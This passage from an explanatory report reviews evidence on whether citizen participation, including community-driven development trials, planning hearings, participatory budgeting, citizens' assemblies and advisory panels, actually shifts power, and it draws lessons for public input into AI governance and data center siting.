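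An earlier experiment by Olken on Indonesian road projects supports these findings. Handing out invitations raised attendance at village meetings about the accounts by 40%, but it did not produce a comparable drop in missing money. Raising the chance of a central government audit reduced missing spending by eight percentage points.

### Two Ugandan trials with different answers

In 2009, Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson's *Power to the People* seemed to show that citizens could supply enough pressure without help from above. It reported an experiment in 50 rural health centers in Uganda. Local organizations told some communities how their clinic was performing, then brought residents and health workers together to agree on improvements. A year later, more people were using those clinics and about a third fewer young children had died. VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?* calls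 the study a landmark, and researchers adapted its design in several countries.

Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, reran the original analysis and reproduced its results. They were confident about the effects on health workers' behavior and clinic use, but less certain about the other effects. The original researchers also worked on a second Ugandan trial that focused on participation alone, which Casey reports was less effective. Residents apparently needed information about their clinic as well as a meeting.

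Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, copied the 2009 design as closely as they could on a larger scale. They compared 187 health centers in 16 Ugandan districts and surveyed 7,288 households around them. Residents received a report card comparing their clinic with the district average. Residents and staff drew up separate plans, then met to agree on a joint "social contract", and facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

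Twenty months later, residents were not monitoring the clinics more closely or using them more often than before. Child mortality and other measures of health had not improved either, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small effects on each of these. But patients received slightly better care and were slightly more satisfied. Treated clinics ran out of key drugs less often, by 5.9 percentage points. Since citizen pressure hadn't increased, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the staff had responded to the program itself.

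To explain the result, Raffler and colleagues put more weight on residents' weak position than on low awareness of the meetings. Fewer than a fifth of households had heard of the meetings, but those in the 2009 trial had reached only about 6% of households. A patient who finds the medicine cabinet empty can't tell whether a nurse sold the drugs or the government never sent them, and would have no way to punish the nurse even if they knew. Voters also could do little through their local councils, where sub-county councilors won by an average of 52 percentage points.

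The effect on the quality of care nearly doubled where government health officials, who can punish a nurse, came to the meetings. That fits the sandwich theory, but the researchers had not assigned officials to meetings at random or planned this comparison in advance. Officials may have gone where the staff were already keen to improve.

Both trials' results may be correct for their own time. The first trial took place about ten years earlier, when many more Ugandan children were dying of causes that a competent clinic could prevent. In the areas of the later trial where child mortality had been highest, the program did reduce it. Raffler and colleagues see a similar pattern across other countries, with larger effects where health was worse at the start. This evidence comes from few studies and a subgroup of one trial, so the explanation is only a good guess. If it is correct, the 2009 program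 saved lives because simple improvements were still available, and it is much weaker evidence that residents gained power over their clinics.

### Participation as "tyranny"

Some critics had expected disappointing results before most of these trials began. In *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001), Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari collected essays by researchers and practitioners who had come to distrust participatory development. The editors argued that participatory language hid the control donors kept, that group decisions strengthened people who were already powerful, and that enthusiasm for participatory methods crowded out others that might have worked better.

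The anthropologist David Mosse described a British-funded farming project in western India, where he had been a consultant. The project based its plans on what villagers said they needed, but villagers quickly worked out what it could supply and asked for that. Staff recorded the requests as local knowledge, which then justified what the project had been set up to deliver. Arnstein's mothers had similarly asked for playgrounds because they assumed nothing better was on offer. De Gramont describes the constraint behind many such cases. A participatory health program, for example, usually can't switch to land rights, even if access to land is what people care about most.

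Sarah White argued in 1996 that agencies and villagers often want different things from the same meeting. In what she called nominal participation, the agency wants legitimacy and people come because they want to be included. In instrumental participation, the agency wants free labor, which burdens the people who provide it. White added that a lack of conflict in a participatory program should make us suspicious, because a real shift in power would give somebody a reason to object.

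The trials support only part of this critique. GoBifo's committees left chiefs in control, as Cooke and Kothari would have predicted. But "tyranny" suggests that participation makes things worse, whereas the villages mostly ended up with more latrines, some extra trade and no more internal conflict than before. The trials can't settle Mosse's point about the agenda, because a survey could find a close match between projects and villagers' stated wishes even if villagers had adjusted those wishes to the project.

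In *Participation: From Tyranny to Transformation?* (2004), Sam Hickey and Giles Mohan accepted much of the critics' case against donor projects. They argued that participation can still transform power relations, but only as part of a wider political project that aims to win rights for excluded people, not just to improve a single aid program. De Gramont reports a similar finding by John Gaventa, a researcher on citizen participation, who saw the best results where people combined several kinds of popular mobilization.

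The evidence for this reply is weaker than the evidence about village committees. Researchers can't assign political movements at random, and those who study successful movements learn little about the ones that collapsed. The advice is also hard for donors to follow because, as de Gramont points out, outside money can damage a movement by making it belong less to its members. Even so, the reply fits the trials fairly well, because the programs tested were mostly short, tied to a grant and careful not to confront local leaders.

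### What carries over to AI

The villages' successes depended partly on conditions that people affected by AI rarely share. Villagers could see whether the latrine worked and whose roof the tarpaulin was on. In Sierra Leone, 95% of respondents said they would trust another member of their community with a financial transaction. Applicants rejected by a hiring algorithm usually don't know one another and can't inspect the software. GoBifo worked less well in the larger villages in its sample, so its low level of elite capture is weak evidence that an advisory panel representing millions of users would avoid capture.

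The disappointing results on power should carry over better to AI governance, because their main causes aren't specific to villages. GoBifo's participants had a budget, a bank account and three and a half years of visits from a facilitator, far more than a public hearing on a welfare algorithm offers. It would be surprising if such a hearing changed who makes decisions when GoBifo barely did. Like villages with hereditary chiefs, AI companies can set up a new committee and leave the existing leaders in control of it.

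The Ugandan results are relevant to proposals to publish the error rates of public algorithms. Claimants who read that a fraud-detection system makes many mistakes are much like the patients with the empty medicine cabinet. They can't tell whether careless staff or bad data caused the mistakes, and they can't penalize those responsible. Publication may still embarrass the agency into small improvements. It could achieve more in a country with competitive elections and courts that hear complaints against the government, which would give claimants some of the leverage the Ugandan patients lacked.

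The researchers' method may be the most useful thing to borrow. They looked for changes in power after the program had ended, in decisions that its rules no longer covered. If an AI company lets a panel of users help write the rules for one model, an evaluator could check whether users have any say over the next model after the panel ends.

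## Who gains when city planning and budgets are opened to residents?

Homeowners in a rich American suburb have most of the leverage that the Ugandan patients lacked. They can see what a developer wants to build next door, vote out the officials who allow it and challenge the permit in court. They also get a public hearing before many projects go ahead, because cities gave neighbors more say after the excesses of urban renewal. If hearings change decisions anywhere, they should do so here, and the evidence suggests that they do, mostly to the benefit of people who were already doing well.

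### Who speaks at planning hearings

Massachusetts towns must keep detailed minutes of public meetings, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used these minutes to study hearings in 97 cities and towns on proposals to build more than one home. The researchers matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register and compared them with everyone else on it.

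| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 |
| Women | 43% | 51% |
| Years registered at current address | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of elections voted in | 50% | 27% |

The register doesn't show who owns a home, so the researchers checked property records for the 85 speakers in one town, Arlington. Renters made up 39% of the town's population but 22% of its speakers. This may be partly because Massachusetts towns have to send notice of a hearing to the owners of neighboring properties, so landlords hear about a project but the tenants living next to it may not.

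Sixty-three percent of the comments opposed the proposed housing, and fewer than 15% supported it. Yet in 2010, 56% of voters in the same towns chose to keep Chapter 40B, a state law that lets developments with some affordable units bypass local zoning where affordable housing is scarce. Einstein and colleagues take the gap as a sign that speakers hold different views from the public. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because speakers and voters answered different questions. Someone can sincerely support affordable housing across the state and still object to a particular building that would overlook their garden.

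The researchers explain that the burdens of a new building fall on a few neighbors, who have strong reason to attend meetings. Its benefits are spread thinly over many people, some of whom don't live in the town yet and can't speak or vote there. Among those who spoke, age and sex didn't predict who opposed a project. Recruiting younger speakers would therefore make the meetings more representative of the town, but it might not make the comments more favorable to housing.

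A similar group of people speaks at city council meetings in California. For *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) transcribed more than 25,000 meetings in 115 cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks in a given year. Among speakers, 62% were white, compared with 46% of other registered voters. Speakers were also older, more often male, and only slightly more likely to own homes (74% against 70%).

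Martin and Venugopal tested whether making meetings easier to attend would reduce the skew by comparing cities before and after they ended remote access. During the pandemic, 96 of the cities let residents speak live by phone or video, and 61 of them later withdrew the option, at different times. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but didn't clearly change what kind of people they were. The skew seems to come mostly from who has a reason to speak.

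Many residents may not object to unrepresentative hearings. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, *Who Should Make Decisions?* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer, 2024) found that the public prefers to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. That preference may help explain why officials can treat such hearings as speaking for the community.

### Whether the comments change what gets built

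In a planning dispute, the developer's first proposal often shows what would have been built if nobody had objected, a comparison that most consultations lack. Einstein and colleagues used meeting minutes to follow two such proposals.

In Cambridge, one of the most liberal cities in the United States, a developer wanted to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. Neighbors complained about density, parking and the risk to their foundations. Planning board members cited these complaints and asked for a parking analysis and an engineering study of the ground. Three months later the developer came back with both studies and a new plan for three homes, with two parking spaces each instead of one. In Worcester, a much poorer city, neighbors fought a plan for 36 condominiums. The developer cut it to 24, met the same opposition and withdrew.

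The Cambridge neighbors could only advise, the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder, yet they got a quarter of the project removed. Their advice mattered because the developer needed permission from a board that was listening to them, and because neighbors who lose at the hearing can sue. Several speakers in the study brought lawyers or were lawyers. One housing lawyer told the researchers that anyone who can delay a development can kill it.

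The researchers chose these two cities partly because their meeting minutes were unusually full, so the cases can't show how often comments matter. A developer's first proposal is also as imperfect a baseline as a city's draft rules, because developers may include an extra unit they plan to give up or leave out whatever they expect the neighbors to fight.

Alexander Sahn's *Public Comment and Public Policy* analyzed about 42,500 comments made to San Francisco's Planning Commission, according to *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), a summary by California YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing. Projects that drew more favorable comments were more likely to win approval. Outcomes matched the wishes of white commenters and neighborhood groups more closely than those of other commenters. An earlier version of the study covered 9,701 agenda items and found that commenters were on average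 21 years older than the median resident, according to California YIMBY's *Stacking the Deck* (2022).

These are correlations, and they may have an innocent explanation, since a badly designed building may attract objections and also deserve to be refused. In an interview, Abundance Podcast's *Alexander Sahn on Exclusionary Zoning*, Sahn said that the commission seldom blocks a project outright and more often slows it down or extracts changes. Developers also talk to likely opponents before they apply, and Sahn suspects that much of the bargaining happens then. The Californian transcripts fit that suspicion. Councils voted unanimously 87% of the time and rejected only about 1% of what came to a vote, so they had probably settled most questions earlier.

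Planning hearings therefore redistribute power from developers and city halls to neighbors as well as legitimizing decisions, but the people who gain are disproportionately older homeowners. Renters looking for a flat gain nothing and may face higher rents. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas, quoted in Planetizen (2022), argues that more chances to comment were never going to help disadvantaged groups, whose problem was "a lack of political power". Einstein and colleagues, however, doubt that returning control to developers would make housing more affordable, and they point out that board members may be no more representative than the people who address them.

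### Aalborg, where the stronger side chose the facts

The Massachusetts neighbors could contest a developer's evidence in ways that most residents can't. An engineer in Andover dismissed one developer's traffic counts because he knew "what kinds of games can be played with numbers", and a man in Foxborough paid for his own traffic study.

In *Rationality and Power* (1998), a study of the city of Aalborg, the Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg described what happens when evidence comes mainly from the stronger side. In the late 1970s, Aalborg's planners drew up a plan to reduce car traffic in the old center and make more room for buses, bicycles and pedestrians. The local Chamber of Industry and Commerce feared that shops would lose customers who came by car. It had no formal authority over the plan, but it dealt directly with officials, and a local newspaper was sympathetic to it.

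Flyvbjerg found that technical analysis in Aalborg often followed decisions instead of guiding them. Officials chose a site for a large bus terminal, for example, and then produced a comparison of sites that supported their choice. Business leaders took it as fact that restricting cars would ruin trade, and the city acted on that claim without good evidence. Over the next decade, the city built many of the parts of the plan that business accepted and weakened or dropped many of the restrictions on cars. Traffic in the center rose, although the plan was meant to cut it substantially.

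Flyvbjerg concluded that power helps to determine what counts as knowledge, and that the strongest parties have the least need to argue from evidence. One city can't show how common this is, and Flyvbjerg chose Aalborg to study it closely, not because it was typical. But the case shows a form of power that a study of hearings will miss. Suppose residents could speak freely at the welfare agency's six meetings, but the only figures on false accusations came from the software's vendor. The residents would have only anecdotes to set against the vendor's data.

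### How Porto Alegre let residents set priorities

Participatory budgeting lets residents say what the city should build, rather than object to someone else's proposal as they would at a planning hearing. It began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.2 million people in southern Brazil. The left-wing Workers' Party introduced it to move spending toward poor districts and break the system in which politicians traded public works for votes.

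Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, sets out the yearly cycle:

1. Officials divide the city into districts and hold assemblies that any resident can attend. They report on the works approved the year before. Residents then discuss what the district lacks, list the investments they want and elect representatives.
2. Some of these representatives, called delegates, meet to turn the lists into a ranking of each district's priorities.
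3. Others, called councilors, join city officials on a participatory council, which sets the criteria for dividing the money. These usually include how many people a project would serve, how poor the district is and how badly it lacks the service.
4. The mayor's staff combine the rankings with the criteria, check what is feasible and add projects of their own. The councilors discuss the resulting investment plan and vote on it.
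5. The elected legislature votes on the whole budget, as it would in any other city.
6. Delegates and councilors follow the works through the year and report faults and delays.

The criteria for dividing the money matter as much as the assemblies. Suppose two districts both rank street paving first, but most streets are dirt in one and only a few are in the other. If the formula gives four points for a severe shortage and one for a mild one, and the city divides the paving money by points, the district with mostly dirt streets gets 80% of it, however many people the other sends to the meeting. A planning hearing has no such formula to offset uneven turnout.

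Residents controlled less than the name "participatory budgeting" suggests. Wages and debt payments came first, which left about half the budget open in cities with healthy finances. Brazilian budgets also authorize spending but don't require it, so a mayor could accept a sewer into the plan and never build it. The assemblies made that more embarrassing, because thousands of people knew what the city had promised.

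Mayors gained from participatory budgeting too. They can introduce it without asking the legislature, which then finds it hard to reject a plan that residents have publicly drawn up. Gonçalves suggests that it may be a way for mayors to increase their power. The process could therefore both give poor residents a say and strengthen the mayor who invited them.

### Who took part, and what they got

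Fewer than a thousand people took part in each of the first two years. By 1992, after the city had built some of the first projects, there were 8,000, and by the late 1990s there were more than 20,000 a year. That was still under 2% of the population, but the participants were a different group from those who attend American hearings. A 2002 survey found that they had lower incomes than the average resident and were more often women and unskilled workers. They were also older, belonged to more associations and felt closer to the Workers' Party. The councilors they elected typically had more education or income than the average resident, so some of the usual skew toward better-off residents reappeared at that level.

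The most likely reason for the difference is that people who lacked basic services, such as a sewer, had more to gain from an assembly than people who already had them. Attendance also jumped after the first public works, which suggests that people came when they saw results.

Gonçalves tested whether participatory budgeting changed spending across Brazil. The data cover 3,650 areas, mostly single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004, and 228 of them used participatory budgeting at some point. The analysis compares changes in spending in areas that adopted it with changes elsewhere, accounting for fixed differences between areas, nationwide changes in each year, trends within each state, and the mayor's party.

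| Outcome | Change associated with participatory budgeting |
|---|---|
| Health and sanitation, share of budget | +3.3 percentage points |
| Housing and urban works, share of budget | −1.5 points |
| Education and culture, share of budget | −1.2 points |
| Administration and planning, share of budget | −1.0 point |
| Total spending per person | No clear change |
| Infant mortality | About 1 to 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 infants |

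Health and sanitation had received 11% of the average budget in 1990, so a shift of three percentage points was large. The drop in infant deaths equals roughly 5–10% of the 1990 rate, which is plausible because dirty water was a major cause of death among Brazilian infants. Spending also seemed to be more effective where residents took part in budgeting. There, the same increase in the share of the budget spent on health and sanitation was associated with a fall in infant mortality about four times as large as elsewhere.

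Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler reached a similar conclusion in a separate analysis. They reported in Good Authority that infant mortality fell by almost 20% in cities that had used participatory budgeting for more than eight years, after they accounted for other political and economic factors. The effect was stronger under Workers' Party mayors. *Public engagement for public health* (2020) also reports a larger reduction where cities had institutionalized the program. If participatory budgeting reduces infant mortality, we would expect the effect to be stronger with time and commitment.

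Committed mayors could also explain this result. Cities chose whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and those that did were richer, more urban and better educated. Controlling for the mayor's party helps, but a mayor who volunteers to share control of the budget may care more about sewers than one from the same party who doesn't volunteer. The evidence is good for an observational study but clearly weaker than the evidence from the village trials.

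The evidence that spending changed is stronger than the evidence that it followed residents' wishes. Gonçalves had no record of what residents voted for in most municipalities and relied mainly on Porto Alegre's list of priorities. Sanitation came first on that list in three of the thirteen years from 1992 to 2004 and housing in five, yet the share spent on housing and urban works fell in municipalities that adopted participatory budgeting. Touchton and Wampler found that education received more money, while Gonçalves found that its share of spending fell and spending per person didn't rise. Open Government Partnership's *Participatory Budgeting* found very little evidence about effects on waste, fraud and accountability because few studies had measured them directly.

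Even a real gain could be temporary. The number of Brazilian municipalities using the method rose from 12 in 1989–92 to 169 in 2001–04, when they held 27% of the population, but some dropped it in every period. The mayor alone decided whether to adopt it, so the next mayor could drop it and end residents' power over the budget.

### What got lost on the way abroad

Well over a thousand cities around the world have since adopted what they call participatory budgeting. The sociologists Gianpaolo Baiocchi and Ernesto Ganuza followed its spread in *Popular Democracy* (2017) and argued that cities copied the open meetings, the lists of proposals and the votes, but mostly left out the administrative changes that had made the votes count.

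Porto Alegre had reorganized city hall around the process. A new planning office close to the mayor took over the budget from the separate departments, which had to work from the assemblies' priorities. A neighborhood leader who wanted a street paved could no longer get it by calling in a favor and had to go to the assembly. Participants also set many of the rules, including the criteria for dividing the money.

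Baiocchi and Ganuza contrast this with Chicago, where Alderman Joe Moore introduced the method in one ward in 2009. Residents decided how to spend the roughly $1.3 million a year that the city gave each alderman for local improvements, and they chose things like sidewalk repairs and bike lanes. But their vote had no connection to the budgets for schools, policing or housing, where the city made most of its choices about rich and poor neighborhoods.

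International agencies helped the method spread by recommending it as a tool of good government that any party could use. Baiocchi and Ganuza think the method became easy to adopt because, presented this way, it no longer threatened anyone. Their account rests on close study of a few places, so it explains how a program can lose its force but doesn't show how many have. It suggests two quick questions for testing any copy of the Brazilian model: what share of the budget do residents decide, and can officials still fund their favorite projects another way?

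### Data centers for AI

Local planning is now one of the few ways ordinary residents can stop part of the AI industry. A large data center needs land, power and often water, and a town or county usually has to approve at least one of them. Few residents have a similar chance to block software, though Oakland's surveillance ordinance requires city agencies to seek the council's approval for some kinds.

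Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion in American data center projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition up to March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the following three months. These sums rely on developers' announced budgets, and a project that neighbors are protesting can also stall for lack of power or customers. The totals show that opposition was growing quickly, but they don't measure how much of the delay it caused.

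A public hearing can achieve little by itself. In December 2023, supervisors in Prince William County, Virginia, listened to residents in a meeting that lasted about 27 hours, then narrowly approved the Digital Gateway, a data center complex on more than 2,000 acres. In August 2025, a judge voided the approval because the county hadn't given proper public notice of the hearing. Opponents who had failed to persuade the board won through a legal rule about how it must consult them, at least until the appeal.

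Residents of Tucson, Arizona, had a chance to influence a city council vote on a proposed complex called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build it on 290 acres outside the city and needed Tucson to annex the land to use city water. Pima County had already approved the land's sale and rezoning by three votes to two in June 2025, and city staff had worked out terms for the annexation. At crowded meetings that summer, residents objected to the project's demand for water and power and to the secrecy around the company that would use the site. On August 6, the council voted unanimously against annexation.

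Residents probably influenced that vote, since the city had been preparing for a deal. Their gains were limited to what the council controlled. Beale kept the site in the county, switched from water cooling to air cooling, and arranged to buy electricity from the local utility. The refusal protected the city's water but didn't stop the data center. Residents now had to take their objections about its electricity use to state regulators, whom the city council couldn't overrule.

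A state can also remove the local decision. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that stops counties and towns from using zoning, noise or lighting rules to restrict certain large data centers and the power plants that supply them. Residents can still speak at a meeting, but there is no longer a local permit for officials to deny. Massachusetts used the same kind of power in Chapter 40B, which lets developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Chapter 40B helps people whom local hearings tend to leave out, while West Virginia's law mainly benefits companies that could already hire lawyers and meet the governor.

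## What happens to the recommendations of citizens' assemblies and advisory panels?

The people who filled Tucson's meetings were talking to a council that was about to vote. By contrast, citizens' assemblies and advisory panels usually disband after submitting their recommendations, and officials spend the following months or years deciding what to do with each one. Few people track the recommendations for that long, so many claims about uptake rest on what a government announced when it received them.

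### What became of 571 proposals in Spain

Font, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Cherry-picking participation*, examined what happened to proposals from 39 participatory processes that town councils in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had run between 2007 and 2011. The processes included participatory budgets, strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off workshops. The researchers took up to 20 proposals from each and traced their outcomes in 2014, using official records and 162 interviews. After they excluded 40 proposals on which key informants contradicted each other, 571 remained. They counted a proposal as not implemented if the council had formally accepted it but then done nothing.

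Councils had fully implemented 35% of the proposals. They had dropped about half of the rest and changed or only partly carried out the others. For example, one council built a project in a different part of town, and another moved a proposed weekday activity to weekends. Three of the 39 processes led to nothing, and in four, councils fully implemented every proposal.

So councils don't simply file residents' ideas in a drawer. But they were choosy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature of a proposal changed its chances when other features stayed the same:

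| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| The governing party and the responsible civil servants both fully support the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| The proposal comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

Councils were also about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one, and 15 points less likely to reject one that came with outside funding. The town's size, wealth and past experience with participation made no clear difference.

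The 35% figure does not measure participants' influence. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead anyway. Politicians and civil servants fully supported 78% of the proposals, which suggests residents mostly asked for things officials were willing to do. Proposals without that support succeeded 17% of the time, which is a better rough guide to how often participants got a reluctant council to act.

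Even that figure may be off, because interviewees were looking back over several years and officials may misremember having always liked a proposal that was later carried out. The sample also leaves out processes so badly run that they left no trace online, and the researchers relied heavily on council staff to say what had been done, so the overall success rate is probably too high. Most of the proposals were for small things such as footpaths, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when residents ask a government to give up a technology it wants.

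### Studies that stop too early

There is plenty of research on forums of ordinary residents chosen by lot, but less of it covers whether governments adopt their recommendations. *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does, 2020) reviews 212 English-language publications from 1984 to 2018 on the consequences of these forums and of similar ones that recruited participants in other ways. The review counts studies rather than adopted recommendations, so it shows what researchers have examined but not how often governments do what an assembly asks.

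Seventy-one of the publications examined whether later policy matched the recommendations, and 87 examined whether anyone in government, the media or campaign groups had considered them. Only 13 looked for a change in how the political system works. That kind of change comes closest to redistributing power, and it is the consequence we know least about.

Comparing a panel's recommendations with later policy can overstate or understate the panel's influence. One study in the review links a Deliberative Poll to the Japanese government's decision to phase out nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, but the disaster was already a strong reason to do so. Another describes a forum on genetic testing that had no clear effect on any decision but got some media attention.

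The effects can also take years to appear. In Canada, a public consultation that included six citizens' juries considered whether surgeons should transplant animal organs into people. A decade later, researchers interviewed the people involved and found that health officials had adopted new standards for consulting the public and used what they had learned in other areas of policy. An evaluator who checked only whether officials had followed the juries' advice on transplants would have missed these effects.

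### France's "unfiltered" climate convention

President Emmanuel Macron made an unusually strong promise to France's Citizens' Convention for Climate. After a fuel tax rise set off the yellow vest protests, the government brought together 150 residents chosen by lot and asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron said their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation. Lawyers helped the members draft many of their proposals as legal text so that parliament could vote on the members' own wording.

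The members met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. About a week later, Macron accepted 146 of them (98%). He rejected a lower speed limit on motorways, a tax on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution.

The proposals then passed through ministries, negotiations with industry and both houses of parliament. Most of the laws that resulted, including a large climate law in August 2021, were weaker than the convention had wanted:

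| What the convention proposed | What France did |
|---|---|
| End domestic flights where the train takes less than four hours | Banned them where the train takes less than two and a half hours |
| Make thorough energy renovation of buildings compulsory by 2040 | Banned landlords in stages from letting the least efficient homes |
| Tax new cars that weigh more than 1.4 tonnes | Taxed those over 1.8 tonnes at first |
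| Hold a referendum on adding environmental protection to Article 1 of the constitution | Held no referendum, because the two houses couldn't agree on the wording |

In early 2021, the members met and rated the government's treatment of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10. The environmental news site Reporterre counted that spring that the government had adopted only about a tenth of the 149 proposals unchanged and had rejected more than half. Reporterre was a critic of the government, made its count before parliament had finished with the climate law, and gave minor and major proposals the same weight. But even a generous recount would come out far below 98%.

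The flight ban shows why influence is hard to work out even when both the proposal and the law are public. In the spring of 2020, before the convention had finished, the government told Air France to give up routes with a rail alternative of under two and a half hours in return for a rescue package. So although the law looks like a diluted version of the convention's idea, the convention doesn't seem to have moved the threshold. It may have helped to turn a condition on one airline into a law for all of them, which stopped competitors from taking over the routes. The weight tax is probably better evidence of influence, since parts of the government had opposed it.

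Macron had promised the convention's members that their work would go through unfiltered. He couldn't have kept that promise alone, because he had no power to make parliament pass a bill unchanged. But he could have sent it the convention's own text, and his party and its allies together had a majority in the lower house. Instead, he sent a bill that his ministers had rewritten. The members had good reason to feel cheated, although they had arguably got more climate policy than most assemblies do.

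### New York's task force and the missing list of algorithms

New York City's task force on automated decision systems was one of the first official advisory panels on public algorithms in the United States. Unlike the French members, its members spent much of their time trying to find out what they were giving advice about.

In 2017, the New York City council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of software they used to make decisions about people, and let residents test it with their own data. City officials and technology companies objected that this would create security risks and expose trade secrets. The council replaced the bill with a weaker one that set up a task force to study the subject, which became law in January 2018. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force's members that May from city agencies, universities,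 advocacy groups and business.

The law required the task force to recommend how the city should explain its automated decisions and deal with any harm they caused, but it didn't require agencies to tell the task force which systems they had. Members also spent months trying to define an automated decision system, and officials worried that a broad definition would include ordinary spreadsheets. In April 2019, nearly a year after the appointments, task force members Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist, and Solon Barocas, an information scientist, told the city council that the city still hadn't given the task force information about any of the systems in use. They warned that the task force could not make meaningful recommendations without examples.

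New York's agencies mostly withheld the evidence, which is a simpler form of the problem in Aalborg, where officials and business leaders shaped it. The task force's members could still discuss principles, and most of their November 2019 report was about those. It recommended that the city set up a central structure to oversee automated decision systems, have agencies report on them and tell the public more about them, but it did not list the systems.

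De Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer on the day the report came out. To sign the order that day, he must have known for some time what the report would recommend, and his own officials chaired the task force. The post would count as a success in an acceptance rate, but we can't tell whether the outside members persuaded the city to create it or the city persuaded them to ask for it.

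How much the task force achieved also depends on the alternative. It produced a new official and a duty on agencies to report, which is more than doing nothing would have produced but much less than Vacca's first bill would have. It reported more than two years after he introduced that bill. Nobody knows whether the bill could have passed, so it would be unfair to blame the task force for its loss. Still, the city was under pressure to disclose its algorithms and was able to offer a panel instead.

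The gains were also fragile. De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, abolished the separate post in early 2022, and a state audit in 2023 found that the city had no effective framework for governing its AI. The reporting duty lasted longer because the council had by then passed a law requiring agencies to disclose their algorithmic tools every year. Some of the task force's critics had wanted such a law from the start.

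### Panels that nobody had to answer

The citizens' panels that campaigners have organized on AI usually have no official expecting their report, as the mayor was expecting the report of New York's task force. In November 2023, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety. Alongside it, Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, ran a People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members, selected at random from the British public, spent several days learning about AI governance and questioning experts.

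The panel asked for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens, a British system of governance centred on citizens, and more public panels like itself. But it wasn't part of the summit, and no government had promised to respond. Diplomats had negotiated the summit's declaration beforehand, so nothing the panel said that week could change it.

Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, take the panel as proof that public input can keep pace with AI governance. The panel did finish on time, which shows that such a panel is feasible but not that anyone will act on its recommendations. Tim Davies led the panel's development and Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data, so they have good reason to present such efforts favorably. Yet they write that the public-input initiatives around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which included an online consultation with thousands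 of participants, "remained firmly on the margin".

Connected by Data has since tried to get citizens a regular place on the agenda. It is the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. The campaign's immediate target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and many groups from Africa, India and Latin America.

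The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting. On July 31, it published practical steps the next Dialogue could take to support a citizens' track, so the first Dialogue had evidently not created one. By September, the Citizens' Track on AI was holding workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. More assemblies would give the campaign more recommendations to present, but the UN would still be free to ignore them. After one Dialogue, it is too early to call the campaign a failure. A standing place at the meeting would be a larger gain than a favorable reply to any single panel.

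### 44 out of 44

In September 2026, two bodies in Britain published recommendations on AI within four days of each other. The government accepted all of the first body's recommendations in under four weeks but missed its deadline for responding to the second.

The first was the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, had set it up a year earlier to advise on new rules for medical AI. Two doctors led it, and more than 12,000 clinicians, patients and members of the public contributed through surveys, public dialogues and written evidence. The commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, and MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepted all of them on October 6.

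The Commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, took this as proof of influence. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government had "listened" to both the Commission and the thousands of people who shaped its advice. He may be right, but the government might also have accepted the recommendations in full because they mostly matched what it already wanted to do, and there are several signs of a close fit.

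MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, the agency's description of the body, lists regulators among the members and says the Commission will help enable commitments the government had already made in its ten-year health plan. According to Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS*, the agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said at the launch that the MHRA would act on the recommendations, a year before they were available. His promise may be sincere, but an agency can safely make one like it only if it doesn't expect recommendations it would be unwilling to carry out.

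The agenda was fairly narrow as well. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Commission's final report, says the people the Commission heard from were debating how to use AI in healthcare, not whether to use it. That may accurately describe what patients think, but it also suited a regulator that wanted to get new devices to patients faster.

A government can also accept a recommendation without changing anything. In March 2025, six months before the Commission began, ministers accepted all 15 recommendations on the same subject from an earlier advisory body, the Regulatory Horizons Council, as HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reported. On the risk that a device works badly for some groups of patients, the UK government replied in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* that existing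 regulations already covered it and that guidance would come from a program the regulator was already running. This reply was reasonable, and it counts as full acceptance of the recommendation.

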